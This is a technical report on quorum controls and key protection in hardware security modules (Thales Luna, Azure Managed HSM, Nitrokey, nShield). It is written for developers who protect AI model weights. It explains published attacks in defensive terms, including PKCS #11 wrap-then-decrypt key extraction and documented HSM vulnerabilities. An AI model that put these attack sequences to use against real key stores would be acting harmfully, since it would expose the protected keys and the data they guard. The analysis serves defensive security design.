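Luna modules from Thales use shares. In Thales' *Multifactor Quorum Authentication*, the module generates a separate secret for each role, such as the Crypto Officer, who can manage and use keys. It can split each secret across up to 16 small USB devices called PED keys. Quorum members present these one at a time to a Luna PED, a hand-held device for entering PINs, and the module's firmware combines the shares.

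With a locally attached PED, the pieces travel to the module over a separate connection and never pass through the host. Members can also protect their PED keys with PINs of 4 to 48 digits, which they type on the PED's keypad. Luna is better than nShield in this respect, because nShield cardholders type their passphrases at the host.

On nShield, the combined secret decrypts the application key, whereas Thales describes the Luna secret as a login credential, which the firmware checks before granting the role. If a flaw in the firmware let an attacker skip that check, he might be able to use the keys without any PED keys. Luna may also encrypt its stored keys in a way that depends on the login secret, which would make such a flaw less useful to him. A developer should ask Thales whether it does before treating the two products as equivalent.

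Few services could run if a quorum of three people had to log in for every request, so Thales offers a setting called activation. The module caches the login secret, and applications authenticate with a second credential, an ordinary string of characters. The quorum has to return only after a restart or a power failure, because the module then erases the cache.

Another setting, auto-activation, preserves the logged-in state for up to two hours without power. This is convenient after a short outage, but a thief who unplugged the module, moved it and restored its power within two hours might find it still logged in. The thief would also need the application's credential, but could have taken that from the host earlier. Developers who use a quorum to guard against physical theft would do well to leave auto-activation off.

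Customers can set a different quorum for each secret. Backing up or restoring keys requires both the Crypto Officer's secret and a domain secret, which determines the modules that may receive copies. A developer could give the domain secret to people other than those who log in, so that copying a key requires both groups to agree. In nShield, by contrast, the administrators can move a recoverable key without the operators.

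### Azure Managed HSM

Microsoft's cloud service Azure Managed HSM uses Shamir's scheme for disaster recovery. Each managed HSM has a security domain, an encrypted file with the keys and credentials that a replacement would need. Microsoft's *Security domain in Managed HSM overview* explains that the customer creates at least three RSA key pairs, sends Microsoft the public keys, and chooses how many of the private keys are needed to decrypt the file. Microsoft recommends a quorum of at least three and wants the private keys kept offline, on separate devices in separate places.

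If Microsoft's data centre burns down, the customer rebuilds the managed HSM from the security domain and a backup of the keys. Microsoft Azure sets out the procedure:

1. The administrator creates a new managed HSM and puts it into recovery mode. It generates an exchange key pair, keeps the private key inside and releases the public key.
2. On a computer of his own, the administrator runs the command `restore-blob`. He gives it the security domain file, the exchange public key, and the private keys of a quorum.
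3. The command decrypts the security domain with the private keys and encrypts it again under the exchange key.
4. The administrator uploads the result, which only the new managed HSM can decrypt.
5. He restores the latest backup of the old keys.

The administrator's computer, not a module, therefore combines the shares. Microsoft's command reference, *az keyvault security-domain*, confirms that the command reads the private keys from files. Microsoft stresses that these keys never leave the computer, which protects them well against a spy on the network. An intruder on the computer itself could still copy the private keys of a whole quorum and the decrypted security domain.

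Using a disconnected computer makes this attack much harder. The `restore-blob` command works offline, and the administrator then needs to carry only the re-encrypted file to a connected machine. This is optional, because the upload command also accepts the private keys directly and does everything in one step. Release notes on PowerShell Gallery show that Microsoft's other command-line tool once had only the one-step import. Microsoft later split the import into three steps so that customers could keep the keys offline.

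Microsoft suggests that customers with very high security needs might store the private keys in their own offline HSM. But the recovery command takes private keys as files, so it can't use a key that the HSM will never export. These customers would need other software, or would have to export the keys from the HSM for the ceremony.

An attacker who obtains the decrypted security domain and a backup of the keys can build their own managed HSM and decrypt the customer's data. Microsoft's remedy is for the customer to decrypt everything with the current keys and start again with a new managed HSM, because the customer cannot move keys to an HSM with a different security domain. For an AI developer, this would mean re-encrypting every stored model.

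He may not need a quorum to get that far. According to Microsoft Azure, a user with the Managed HSM Administrator role can download the security domain again under a new set of key pairs, an option Microsoft offers to customers who have lost or want to replace their keys. But one person can generate three key pairs, so a dishonest administrator could make a copy that only he can open. Microsoft advises customers to set up alerts for such downloads and to grant the role only for limited periods. These precautions matter because the quorum protects copies of the file but not access to the running service.

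Replacing the private keys doesn't invalidate old copies of the security domain either, since only the encryption around it changes. Someone who kept an old copy and a quorum of the old private keys can still open that copy.

For everyday decryption, Microsoft relies on role-based access control rather than the security domain, so one account with the right permission can unwrap data keys. An attacker who steals that account can unwrap them without involving the people who hold the offline keys.

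### SmartCard-HSM and Nitrokey

The SmartCard-HSM is an inexpensive module the size of a card or USB stick. The German company Nitrokey sells the Nitrokey HSM 2, a USB device that works with the same software. The device exports a key only after encrypting it under a 256-bit AES key called the Device Key Encryption Key (DKEK). A second device can read the backup only if the owner has given both devices the same DKEK.

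Nitrokey's *Initialization and using DKEK* describes how the device builds this key from one or more shares. It uses an operation called XOR, which compares two strings of bits and writes 1 wherever they differ. The device starts with a buffer full of zeros and XORs each share into it. With shares only four bits long, the calculation might run:

- 0000 XOR 1011 = 1011, after the first share
- 1011 XOR 0110 = 1101, after the second share

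The result, 1101, is the DKEK. Unlike in Shamir's scheme, all the shares are necessary. If one is missing, every value of the DKEK is equally likely. The device does this calculation internally.

However, each share comes from a password-protected file on the host. According to the manual for *sc-hsm-tool*, OpenSC's open-source program for managing the device, the program asks for the password, decrypts the share and then imports it. The plaintext share is therefore in host memory before it reaches the device.

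The product's threshold scheme is an extra layer that runs on the host. Instead of asking for a password, the program can generate a random one and split it, for example into five pieces, any three of which can rebuild it. SSLTrust's *M of N Setup with NitroKey HSM* describes a two-of-four setup. Each custodian in turn reads a number from the screen, keeps it secret, presses Enter and leaves. To restore the key on a new device, two custodians type in their numbers, and the program rebuilds the password, decrypts the share and sends it to the device.

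SSLTrust uses only one DKEK share. XOR with zeros changes nothing, so that share is the entire DKEK. The host holds it in plaintext during set-up and recovery, when a malicious program on the host could copy it even if the custodians followed the procedure perfectly. An intruder with that copy and the backup files can decrypt every key the device has exported under the DKEK.

Andreas Schwier, whose company makes the SmartCard-HSM, announced this threshold scheme on a mailing list and claimed that it was even more secure than the existing shares because losing one piece no longer meant losing the key (Schwier, 2013). That improves availability but doesn't protect against an intruder on the host. SSLTrust calls the scheme more elegant than those of some bigger manufacturers, which also seems too generous, since an nShield module doesn't expose its secret this way.

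Owners can reduce the danger by running the program on a computer that has never been online. They can also create two DKEK shares and import each from a different computer, so that neither computer ever holds the whole DKEK. This assumes the device keeps its half-finished state when it moves between them. Or they can give up transferable backups by initialising the device with zero shares. The device then generates the DKEK itself, and only that device can read the keys it exports.

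The same device also offers an approval quorum. *Integrating n-of-m threshold scheme* (Schwier, 2015) describes how several users each sign a challenge from the device, using a private key on a device of their own, before it allows access to its keys. OpenSC's manual gives the example of a device that requires two of five registered public keys. Nobody can use a key, including for decryption, until enough members have authenticated, but the members do not approve each decryption separately.

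Nitrokey's *N-of-m Schemes* describes the two schemes, one for sharing key material and passwords and one for controlling access to the device. According to the documentation, the second so far works only with a separate toolkit, OpenSCDP. A seller could truthfully advertise either as "M of N", but the first uses shares and exposes the key-encryption key to the host, while the second uses no shares and leaves the protected keys inside the device.

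### Choosing between shares and signatures

Companies that safeguard digital currencies have to make the same choice. Many hold a master key in an HSM and use software to count signed approvals before each transaction. Porechna (2026), in *Threshold Authorization Without Threshold Signatures*, points out that such a system relies on trusted code and contains no secret that only a full quorum could reach. An attacker who steals three approvers' signing keys can authorise anything that three approvers can, and he needs no signing keys if he finds a flaw in the code that counts approvals.

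Shares combined in the module protect a key better against such a flaw. An nShield module does not contain the logical token while the operator cards are in their owners' safes, so defective firmware cannot reveal it. An attacker who steals the module and replaces all its software still has to find three cards, unless he has the means of recovery. With an approval quorum, the module always contains everything needed to use the key. This seems the strongest reason to prefer shares for a key that is unused most of the time, such as one that protects archived models.

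The advantage lasts only until the cardholders load the key, so shares and signatures offer similar protection for a service that keeps its key loaded.

Signatures have advantages of their own, especially for keys that people use often:

- They identify the approvers. Google's service lists the public keys that have approved a proposal. A secret rebuilt from shares gives no clue to who supplied them, so the module has to keep a separate log.
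- They make it easy to replace a member. Once the administrators remove her public key, her private key is useless. An old share may keep its value for as long as somebody has an old copy of the encrypted data, as with Azure's security domain.
- They need no card reader at the module. A member can sign anywhere, and her private key can stay in a token of her own.
- They can apply to a single operation. A quorum could in principle approve the unwrapping of one particular data key and nothing else, although none of the cloud services above offers this for decryption.

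Porechna proposes combining the two. Each member signs the request and also contributes to a number called a seal, which the module checks before it uses the master key. Two secret numbers, k₁ and k₂, determine the seal:

seal = k₁x + k₂

Here x is a hash (a short fingerprint) of the exact request. Nobody knows k₁ or k₂, because each member holds only a Shamir share of each. A member multiplies her share of k₁ by x and adds her share of k₂. The results from a quorum can then be combined into the seal the same way as ordinary shares.

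Take a small example with a quorum of two, again modulo 17. If k₁ = 3, k₂ = 2 and the request has x = 4, the seal should be 3 × 4 + 2 = 14. The first member holds the shares 8 and 3, and the second holds 13 and 4. The first calculates 8 × 4 + 3 = 35, which is 1 modulo 17, and the second calculates 13 × 4 + 4 = 56, which is 5. Extending the line through these two values back to zero gives 1 − 4 = −3, which is 14 modulo 17, the same as the expected seal.

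Members can use each pair of secret numbers only once, because they reveal their shares for the module to check, so they have to prepare a supply of pairs in advance. But an attacker who steals three signing keys and no shares cannot produce a seal, and a seal for one request does not work for another. If the scheme were used for model weights, x could include the wrapped data key, so that members would approve opening one particular model.

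The design still depends on firmware. The master key is whole inside the module, so an attacker who can make the firmware skip both checks can use it. Standard modules cannot run the checks, so a developer would have to write code for a module that accepts custom programs. Porechna works for a company in this field, and the paper is a proposal with a mathematical security argument, which is weaker evidence than experience with a finished product.

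Without such custom code, a developer can come close by using shares to load the long-term key and a separate approval system on the host to decide on each request. The approval system would be ordinary software, so it would stop a careless or dishonest employee but not an intruder who controls the host.

The table below compares the quorums for a developer who wants to keep a weight-encryption key away from the host. The baseline is a share quorum on Entrust (2026) modules.

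| Quorum | What each member holds | Where the combination happens | What a firmware flaw could bypass | Is decryption covered? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nShield operator cards | Encrypted share of a secret that opens the key | In the module | Limits on a loaded key, but not the need for the cards to load it | Loading only |
| AWS CloudHSM | Private signing key | Nowhere | The whole quorum | Unwrapping yes, decryption no |
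| Google Single-tenant Cloud HSM | Private signing key | Nowhere | The whole quorum | No, but a quorum must renew the service every 120 days |
| Thales Luna PED keys | Piece of a login secret | In the module | The login check, and perhaps the whole quorum | Login only; rarely needed after activation |
| Azure security domain | Private key that helps to decrypt a recovery file | On the administrator's computer | Protection of the running service, but not the encryption of the file | No, recovery only |
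| SmartCard-HSM, split password | Piece of a password | On the host | Protection of the DKEK in the device, but not of the encrypted share file | No, backup and restoration only |
| SmartCard-HSM, public-key login | Private signing key | Nowhere | The whole quorum | Access to the keys, but not each decryption |

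## Formal analysis: when permitted commands reveal a key

A module that blocks plaintext export of a key can still reveal it through two commands that are each allowed. In formal analysis, researchers write each command as a rule that specifies what the caller must have and what the module returns, and a program searches for any sequence of commands that puts a secret key on the host. The attacker in these models can send any command but cannot open the device or break a cipher.

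Most of this research concerns PKCS #11, the standard interface that nShield, AWS CloudHSM and many other modules support.

### Wrapping and then decrypting

Besides its handle, each key in PKCS #11 has attributes, mostly yes-or-no settings that control what the module will do with it:

- Sensitive means that the module will not output the key in plaintext. Nobody can switch this off once it is on.
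- Extractable means that the module may output the key in wrapped form. Nobody can switch this on once it is off, so a non-extractable key cannot leave even in encrypted form.
- Wrap and unwrap allow the key to encrypt other keys for export and to decrypt them on import.
- Encrypt and decrypt allow the key to process ordinary data.

In *On the Security of PKCS #11* (2003), Clulow showed that some of these settings conflict. Suppose an intruder wants a key T, which is sensitive but extractable, and the module also holds a key K that is allowed to both wrap and decrypt.

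1. The intruder asks the module to wrap T under K, and the module returns a ciphertext.
2. He sends the ciphertext back and asks the module to decrypt it with K, as if it were ordinary data. The module returns T in plaintext.

The module cannot tell a wrapped key from any other ciphertext, so it carries out the command. The standard's designers had claimed that an intruder who stole a user's PIN could not compromise sensitive keys, because "a key that is sensitive will always remain sensitive". T is still marked sensitive inside the module, but the intruder now has a copy outside it.

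If K is allowed to wrap but not decrypt, the intruder may be able to enable decryption, because PKCS #11 lets users switch most attributes on and off. A wrapped key also carries no record of its attributes, so someone who has K in wrapped form can import it twice, once as a key that wraps and once as a key that decrypts. Clulow recommended binding the attributes to the wrapped key cryptographically, as nShield does in its key blobs.

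Making T non-extractable stops the attack at the first step, but Clulow also found attacks that work on non-extractable keys. One used a command that derives a new key by XORing a known pattern onto an existing key. With 65,536 related copies of a 56-bit key for DES, an older cipher, an attacker would need about 2^39 guesses to find the original. A circuit board costing about $1,000 could make that many guesses in 22 hours. A 256-bit AES key would still take about 2^239 guesses, so this method does not threaten a modern weight key. A developer should still forbid key derivation where the application doesn't need it.

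### Simple fixes and new attacks

An obvious remedy is to forbid any key from having both the wrap and decrypt attributes. Delaune, Kremer and Steel, in *Formal Analysis of PKCS#11*, tested this and other fixes by turning the core of the standard into rules. In simplified notation, two of them are:

handle(K), handle(T); wrap(K), extractable(T) → enc(T, K)

handle(K), enc(T, K); decrypt(K) → T

In each rule, the attacker must already have the items before the semicolon, the attributes after it must be on, and he learns whatever follows the arrow. Applying one rule after the other gives Clulow's attack. Other rules switch attributes on and off. A program called a model checker explores every situation the rules can produce. The researchers fixed the number of keys and handles to keep the search finite.

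They began with a target key T and a second key K in the module, neither known to the attacker, and a key of the attacker's own outside it. They then added one restriction at a time:

- With no extra restrictions, the program found the wrap-then-decrypt attack in 4.5 seconds.
- They banned the combination of wrap and decrypt, and made both settings permanent so that the attacker could not use them in turn. The program found that he could encrypt his own key under K and ask the module to unwrap the result. The module then held a key he knew, and he could export T under it.
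- They also banned unwrap with encrypt. The attacker could now wrap K under itself and unwrap it again, which gave him a second handle to the same key. He used one handle to wrap T and the other to decrypt it.
- When they banned wrap with unwrap as well, the program found no attack, even with four handles for each key.

Adding public-key encryption brought the problem back, because anyone can encrypt their own key under a public key and have the module unwrap it. The researchers therefore turned to a newer feature of PKCS #11. Only the security officer, an administrative user, can mark a wrapping key as trusted. If a key has the wrap-with-trusted attribute, the module will wrap it only under a trusted key, and nobody can remove this restriction.

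Even this failed at first, because the trusted key lacked the restriction that T had. The attacker exported the trusted key under a key he had planted, then used the trusted key to decrypt T. Once the trusted key had the same restriction, the program found no attack.

A developer relying on intuition would probably have stopped at the first ban. But a search limited to a few keys cannot rule out an attack that needs more.

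### Tests on real devices

Manufacturers can restrict the interface in ways the standard does not require, so a flaw in PKCS #11 may not exist in every product. Researchers in Italy and France built a program called Tookan to test devices for such flaws. It sends commands to a device to learn which ones the device supports, builds a model of the device, and searches the model for attacks. It then tries each attack on the device itself to rule out false alarms.

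Focardi and colleagues (2010), in *Attacking and Fixing PKCS#11 Security Tokens*, reported that 9 of 17 commercial devices were vulnerable and the other 8 had severely restricted functions. In a talk with the same title, Steel (2011) raised the count to 10 of 18. In the results published online by secgroup, the Venice part of the team, every device that could wrap sensitive keys was vulnerable. The others were safe from wrapping attacks because they lacked this function.

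In six of the ten vulnerable devices, the first attack Tookan found was a plain request for a sensitive key rather than a subtle sequence of commands. The device returned the key in plaintext, in violation of the standard.

These results do not give a failure rate for the modules an AI developer would buy. All 18 devices were USB tokens or smartcards, the researchers did not choose them at random, and the tests are about fifteen years old. The closest thing to a large module was a software simulator for one made by Eracom, and the simulator was vulnerable to the wrap-then-decrypt attack.

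The attack no longer takes much skill. *Adaptive Exploit Generation against Security Devices and Security APIs* (2024) describes a program that generates attack code automatically, and in one of the paper's PKCS #11 experiments the program produced the wrap-then-decrypt attack. The researchers planted one vulnerable key in each experiment, so the results are evidence of how easily someone can exploit a bad setting, but not of how common bad settings are.

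### A configuration with a machine-checked proof

Cloud customers usually have to accept the standard interface as it is. In *A Formally Verified Configuration for Hardware Security Modules in the Cloud*, Focardi and Luccio (2021) wanted a configuration that keeps important keys inside the module while leaving every command available to applications. They wrote that the then-current version of PKCS #11 neither prevented nor mentioned the known attacks.

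The analysis divides the module's users into three roles. Normal users are the accounts that applications log in with, key managers create and manage wrapping keys, and the security officer marks keys as trusted. The attacker can take over any normal user and send any command that user may send, but cannot act as a key manager or the security officer. The user who creates a key owns it, and others may use the key but not change its attributes.

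The configuration has five rules:

1. Create every sensitive key either with wrap-with-trusted on or with extractable off.
2. Mark as trusted only those keys that a key manager generated for the purpose.
3. Allow these keys to wrap and unwrap, and never to do anything else.
4. Make them non-extractable from the start.
5. Generate them inside the module, and never import them.

Rule 3 blocks the wrap-then-decrypt attack, and rule 5 prevents an attacker from planting a wrapping key he knows. Rule 4 stops him from exporting a trusted key and importing a second copy with different attributes. Rule 4 also prevents developers from backing up a trusted key with the standard's own commands, so they have to rely on the provider's system for copying keys between modules.

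On AWS CloudHSM, an ordinary user account can serve as a key manager if no application has its password. This account shares its wrapping key with the application's account. According to the AWS manual that Focardi and Luccio quote, the application can then use the key but not change its attributes.

They modeled the configuration in Tamarin, a program that proves properties of security protocols. Tamarin proved that the attacker never learns a trusted key, a key created as non-extractable, or a key created with wrap-with-trusted on. Unlike the earlier search, the proof holds for any number of users, keys and sessions. It took about a minute and a half on a 2018 laptop.

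The model covers symmetric encryption and wrapping. Focardi and Luccio write that it can express all known attacks of this kind. That claim seems too strong, because the model leaves out the derivation commands that some of Clulow's attacks use. Rule 3 forbids derivation for trusted keys, but not for others.

The proof also assumes, beyond the five rules, that whenever the model unwraps a key under a trusted key, the new copy has wrap-with-trusted on. But Focardi and Luccio explain elsewhere that the caller can specify the attributes of a key he unwraps. If a module let him leave wrap-with-trusted off, an intruder could apparently wrap a protected data key under the trusted key, unwrap a second copy without the restriction, and export that copy under a key he knows, without exposing the trusted key.

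A developer can probably close this gap with an unwrap template, a list of attributes that a wrapping key imposes on everything it unwraps. Focardi and Luccio reject such templates as a defence because users can change attributes afterwards. But nobody can switch off wrap-with-trusted, so a template that imposes it should work.

### Settings for a key that protects weights

The right settings depend on whether the developer wants the host or the module to decrypt the weights. If the host decrypts them, the module has to return the data key in plaintext, and the simplest long-term key is one that decrypts data and never wraps. If the module decrypts them, the long-term key should be a trusted key that wraps and never decrypts, and the data key also needs protection. The table applies Focardi and Luccio's rules to both cases and forbids derivation as an extra precaution.

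| Attribute | Long-term key when the host gets the data key | Long-term key when the data key stays inside | Data key that stays inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | On | On | On |
| Extractable | Off | Off | On, so that the host can store it in wrapped form |
| Wrap-with-trusted | Not needed | Not needed | On, including after every unwrapping |
| Trusted | Off | On | Off |
| Wrap and unwrap | Off | On | Off |
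| Encrypt and decrypt | On | Off | On |
| Derive other keys | Off | Off | Off |

In both cases the developer should generate the long-term key in the module and let a separate account own it, so that an intruder who takes over the application cannot change the key's attributes.

The long-term key's extractable setting has to be off from the moment of creation to keep the key inside the module. If someone later gives that key permission to both wrap and decrypt, it still stays in the module, but an intruder can use it to expose other keys, including data keys that were supposed to remain there.

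### What a quorum adds

If wrapping on AWS CloudHSM requires a quorum of three, an intruder cannot carry out the first step of Clulow's attack unless three members sign. The intruder may not need that step, because CloudHSM requires no signatures for decryption. If the developer once wrapped T under K for a legitimate backup, and K may also decrypt, an intruder who finds the backup file can have the module decrypt it. The quorum on wrapping is therefore useful only if K cannot decrypt.

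The people who approve requests also see them one at a time. In one of the attacks that Delaune and colleagues found, the intruder wraps a key under itself and later unwraps it. A busy approver could mistake these requests for a backup and a test of the backup. A sequence of requests can be dangerous even if three people approve each one, so the developer still needs the rules. Where either a permanent attribute or a quorum would work, the attribute is better, because signatures can't make a non-extractable key extractable through PKCS #11.

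Focardi and Luccio's proof holds only if the key managers and the security officer are honest and no attacker takes over their accounts, so a quorum is most valuable for those roles. Clulow had already noticed that PKCS #11 does not require two people for the security officer's work. He thought that such a requirement would stop a single malicious officer but not a conspiracy. A developer who puts these roles under a quorum of three has to trust only that no three members will collude or sign without checking. The quorum would have to cover marking keys as trusted, resetting passwords and changing attributes.

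nShield's operator cards do not have this effect, so only a loaded key's permissions can prevent a dangerous sequence of commands.

### Flaws that the models leave out

A proof about PKCS #11 applies to a real module only if the firmware follows the rules in the model. The firmware in the six devices that returned sensitive keys on request did not follow them. An attack can also depend on timing. *Automated analysis of security protocols with global state* (2014) describes a module that checks that wrapping is off for a key before switching decryption on. If an attacker can interrupt the module between the check and the change, he can switch wrapping on, wrap a key, and then let the module finish switching decryption on. The researchers found this attack when they removed the locks that prevent such interruptions.

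Some weaknesses lie below the interface. The team in Venice examined the messages between the PKCS #11 software on the host and five tokens and cards, and secgroup's *APDU-level attacks on crypto tokens* reports vulnerabilities at that level. Delaune and colleagues warn that their analysis does not cover flaws in particular ciphers. The models also assume intact hardware, so they cannot rule out an attack by someone who opens the module or measures its power consumption.

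Focardi and Luccio define security as keeping sensitive keys confidential. They deliberately leave out misuse of those keys through the interface, which is the most important omission for model weights. They write that an attacker with access to the interface can decrypt any data that the user he impersonates could decrypt, and their model even gives him free use of every key that may encrypt or decrypt. The Tamarin proofs therefore still hold if an intruder gets the module to decrypt every data key.

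## Laboratory attacks on the modules

The formal proofs assume correct firmware and intact hardware, but few outsiders have tested whether real modules meet those assumptions. *Everybody be Cool, This is a Robbery!* (2019), an account by the cryptocurrency-wallet company Ledger of its own attack, explains that security teams seldom examine the modules because they are expensive and kept in secure locations. Four public cases between 2001 and 2025 show different ways the assumptions can fail, but they are too few to show how often this happens.

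### The IBM 4758, 2001

The IBM 4758 was a module on a plug-in card that banks used to guard the keys for their cash machines. Its standard software, the Common Cryptographic Architecture (CCA), was supposed to require at least two people for sensitive procedures, according to the University of Cambridge's *Extracting a 3DES key from an IBM 4758*. Clayton and Bond, in *Experience Using a Low-Cost FPGA Design to Crack DES Keys*, showed that one person was enough.

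The attacker had to be an insider with access to the module and permission to combine key parts, a permission that perhaps three or four people in a bank held. The attack took a single session of about ten minutes, then about two days of computing on a $995 circuit board. It gave the attacker every exportable key in the module, including the keys the bank used to calculate its customers' PINs.

The control he defeated resembled a quorum. Banks exchanged their top-level keys in three parts, and three officers each entered one part into the module, which combined them using XOR. As Clayton and Bond explain, no officer could learn the key without the others, but any officer could change it by changing his own part. An officer acting alone could also enter random values in place of his colleagues' parts. nShield's operator cards don't have this weakness, because the module rejects an altered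 share and the cards unlock an existing secret instead of setting a new key.

The attack also relied on DES keys being short. The board would have taken about 35 years on average to find one particular key, but it could search for 16,384 related keys at once and the attack needed only one of them, so the actual searches took between 5 and 37 hours. Like Clulow's derivation attack, it would be far too slow to find a 256-bit key.

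IBM fixed the software in February 2002, partly by separating the job of entering key parts from the job of testing the finished key. Arnold (2002), writing from IBM on the Bugtraq security mailing list, added that nobody had reported a real attack by this method.

Ordinary bank procedures had already made the attack harder. An earlier theoretical version needed three sessions with the module, spread over weeks, but a bank's first round of audit usually took less than three days, so Clayton and Bond had to redesign the attack to work in a single session. They also point out that auditors find unauthorised reading much harder to detect than unauthorised changes. The same difficulty applies to model weights, since stealing a key doesn't falsify any account balance.

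### SafeNet Luna, 2015

A logged-in user of a SafeNet Luna module could bypass its restrictions on exporting keys, according to *CVE-2015-5464 Detail* (2015) in the US National Vulnerability Database. The attacker needed the crypto user or crypto officer role in a partition, a section of the module with its own keys and users. *CVE-2015-5464* (2015), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, lists the Luna G5, PCI-E and SA as affected.

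Utimaco (2015), another manufacturer, responded by telling its customers not to rely on default settings. Its remedy for this flaw was to forbid keys from deriving other keys, so the attack seems to be the same kind as the derivation attack Clulow had published twelve years earlier.

A quorum at login would have kept out an attacker who had no credentials. It would probably not have stopped an intruder on the host of an activated Luna, because an application there can log in with a text password after the quorum members have left. That intruder could have turned temporary use of a key into a permanent copy, which making the key non-exportable should prevent.

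### Ledger's attack on a commercial module, 2019

Jean-Baptiste Bédrune and Gabriel Campana, of Ledger's security team, achieved the most complete break of the four. They assumed an intruder who controls the host but has no credentials for the module. They found 14 vulnerabilities, the most serious of which let the intruder run his own code inside the device. He could then copy every key it protected, make its random numbers predictable, and install a backdoor that survived firmware updates.

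The manufacturer released new firmware that fixed the flaws. Ledger did not name the manufacturer, but Surdhar (2019), in *Entrust response to SSTIC HSM security vulnerability*, wrote that Thales/Gemalto had disclosed working with Ledger and had fixed its vulnerable products.

This module encrypted its sensitive keys but also contained the key that decrypted them, so an attacker who had broken into it could read them all. A quorum that worked as a login check would not have helped, because Ledger's team could disable the check. A share quorum would have protected any key whose cards were still in their owners' safes. But a backdoor can capture the key when the cardholders present their cards, and every new key the module generates for them is predictable if its random numbers are.

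Surdhar, then Entrust's chief security officer, gave several reasons why nShield modules were not vulnerable to these attacks:

- The modules load only firmware that Entrust has signed, and cannot return to older versions with known flaws.
- Customers' own programs run in an isolated area of the module without administrator privileges.
- The PKCS #11 software runs on the host and translates requests into nShield's own commands, so a memory error in that software does not put an attacker inside the module.

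Moving the PKCS #11 software to the host is a real design difference because it takes a large body of code out of the module. The other reasons are less conclusive. Ledger bypassed the firmware signature check on the module it attacked, so having such a check does not prove that it works. An nShield module also still has to interpret commands from an untrusted host. Surdhar wrote that the module checks them extensively, but he was defending his own company's product.

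### nShield appliances, 2025

Entrust sells some of its modules inside network appliances, which are small servers built around an nShield card. In 2025, outside testers reported that someone with physical access could tamper with the server part of the nShield Connect XC, 5c and HSMi.

MITRE, which maintains the public catalogue of software flaws, describes an attacker who reaches the appliance's internal components without leaving evidence (*CVE-2025-59703*, 2025). According to INCIBE's *CVE-2025-59693* (2025), an attacker could get debugging access to the chassis management board, a circuit board outside the nShield card. Tenable's *CVE-2025-59694* describes permanent changes to the board's firmware, which could affect how the appliance starts. According to NVD's *CVE-2025-59702*, an attacker with elevated privileges could falsify tamper events.

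The testers did not reach the embedded card or its keys, according to Entrust's *Understanding the nShield Connect Appliance Security Advisory, published August 28, 2025* (2025). Entrust released a software update that blocks the access the testers gained through a USB port, and wrote that no customer had reported an attack. Tenable lists versions 13.6.12 and 13.9.0 as patched.

Entrust also stressed that the attack required hands-on access. This may be true of the USB attack, but INCIBE's *CVE-2025-59695* (2025) describes a flaw that let anyone with root access (full administrative control) to the operating system alter the board's firmware. An intruder who gained root access over the network might have used this flaw to keep access to the appliance.

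A quorum made no difference to these tests, because nobody extracted a key, but it could affect what an attacker does next. An attacker who controls the appliance's server is presumably in much the same position as an intruder on the host, and can wait for three cardholders to load the key before misusing it. An intact seal and a clean tamper log do not prove that nobody has opened an unpatched appliance.

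Published severity scores are a poor guide to which flaws matter most here. INCIBE lists the debugging flaw in the nShield appliance at 9.8 out of 10 and the Luna export flaw at 1.3, although on an older version of the scale. The Luna flaw seems more serious for a developer who relies on a module to protect weights, because it could release the key itself.

### What a compromised nShield module would yield

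None of these attackers read the memory of an nShield module, but Entrust's documents show what an attacker would find there. The table covers an attacker who can read the module's flash and RAM and has copied the key blobs from the host, but has no smartcards. It shows whether he can obtain an application key that requires three of five operator cards.

| State of the module | Secrets in flash | Secrets in RAM | Can he obtain the application key? |
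|---|---|---|---|
| No cards presented since the last restart | Module key and signing keys | Neither the logical token nor the application key | No |
| Cards presented, key still loaded | The same | Logical token and application key | Yes |
| Key and token unloaded before he broke in | The same | Neither | No |
| Key and token unloaded after he broke in | The same | Neither, but he may have copied both | Yes, if he copied either |

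#### Before anyone presents a card

The attacker gets the module key. It may be encrypted in flash, but encryption would not stop someone who runs code inside the module, because the firmware has to be able to decrypt the key. The attacker still cannot open the application key's blob without the cards, so the quorum protects that key as the developer intended.

An attacker who has the module key can still open key blobs that need no card. A softcard is then protected only by its passphrase. Stolen operator cards also become more useful to him, since he can answer their challenge with his own equipment and test passphrases without the module's delays. Every module in the installation has the same module key, so besides replacing the compromised device, the developer would have to change the module key and issue new cards.

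The flash also contains two private keys, one that the module uses to sign certificates about the keys it creates and one that it uses to sign its audit log. With copies of both, the attacker could forge a certificate for a key that permits export, or produce a log that omits their own operations. After a suspected break-in, a developer should not rely on evidence signed by that module.

#### While the key is loaded

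With the application key from RAM, the attacker can unwrap every matching data key on his own computer. The logical token may be even more useful to him, because it opens every key blob under the same card set, including blobs for keys that nobody loaded that day. If one card set protects the current model and ten archived ones, each with its own application key, opening the current model exposes the keys to all eleven. Separate card sets would limit the loss to one model, but there would be more cards to keep safe.

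#### After the key is unloaded

The module erases a key or token from RAM when a program destroys the last handle to it. The key and token are separate objects, so a program that destroys only the key may leave the token in RAM. The key also stays loaded while a second program has its own handle to it. The Clear Unit command avoids both problems by erasing all loaded keys, tokens and shares and restarting the module.

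An attacker who breaks into the module after the key is erased gains no more than one who broke in before the cardholders came. If the attacker was already inside, erasing the key does not remove the copies he has made. Three people who load a key for 20 minutes once a month expose it for four hours a year, whereas a persistent card set may expose it all year. Short sessions therefore help against someone who steals or breaks into the module at a random moment, but they do little against a backdoor, which needs only one session.

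### What certification covers

The FIPS certificate of the nShield 5s covers only the card, up to the heat sink and the outer edge of the resin around the circuit board. The server of an nShield 5c appliance is outside this boundary, so the flaws found there do not contradict the card's certificate. But a buyer of the appliance received less assurance than the certificate might suggest.

The IBM 4758 had a similar gap. Its hardware and firmware were certified at Level 4, the highest level of the earlier FIPS 140-1 standard, and its operating system at Level 3. But according to the University of Cambridge, nobody had validated the CCA software, which supplied the commands that Clayton and Bond exploited. The Entrust nShield 5s does better, since its policy lists the module's own commands among the services it describes.

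Level 3 physical security on the nShield 5s consists mainly of hard, opaque resin, which the owner should inspect every month. The module also shuts down below 2 °C, above 95 °C, or when its supply voltage leaves a set range. Shutting down clears the application key from RAM but leaves the module key in flash. The policy mentions no sensor that erases the module key when someone cuts through the resin, whereas the IBM 4758 had a protective membrane and sensors for temperature and X-rays. A patient thief might therefore extract the module key from an nShield 5s, but would still need the cards.

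The policy marks two headings as "not applicable": non-invasive security, and mitigation of other attacks, where a manufacturer can claim further defences. Non-invasive attacks measure a device's power consumption, electromagnetic emissions or timing without opening it. The certificate is no evidence that the module would resist such attacks, though neither entry means that it failed a test. The gap matters most while the application key is loaded, because an intruder on the host could then request many decryptions while an accomplice near the module measured them.

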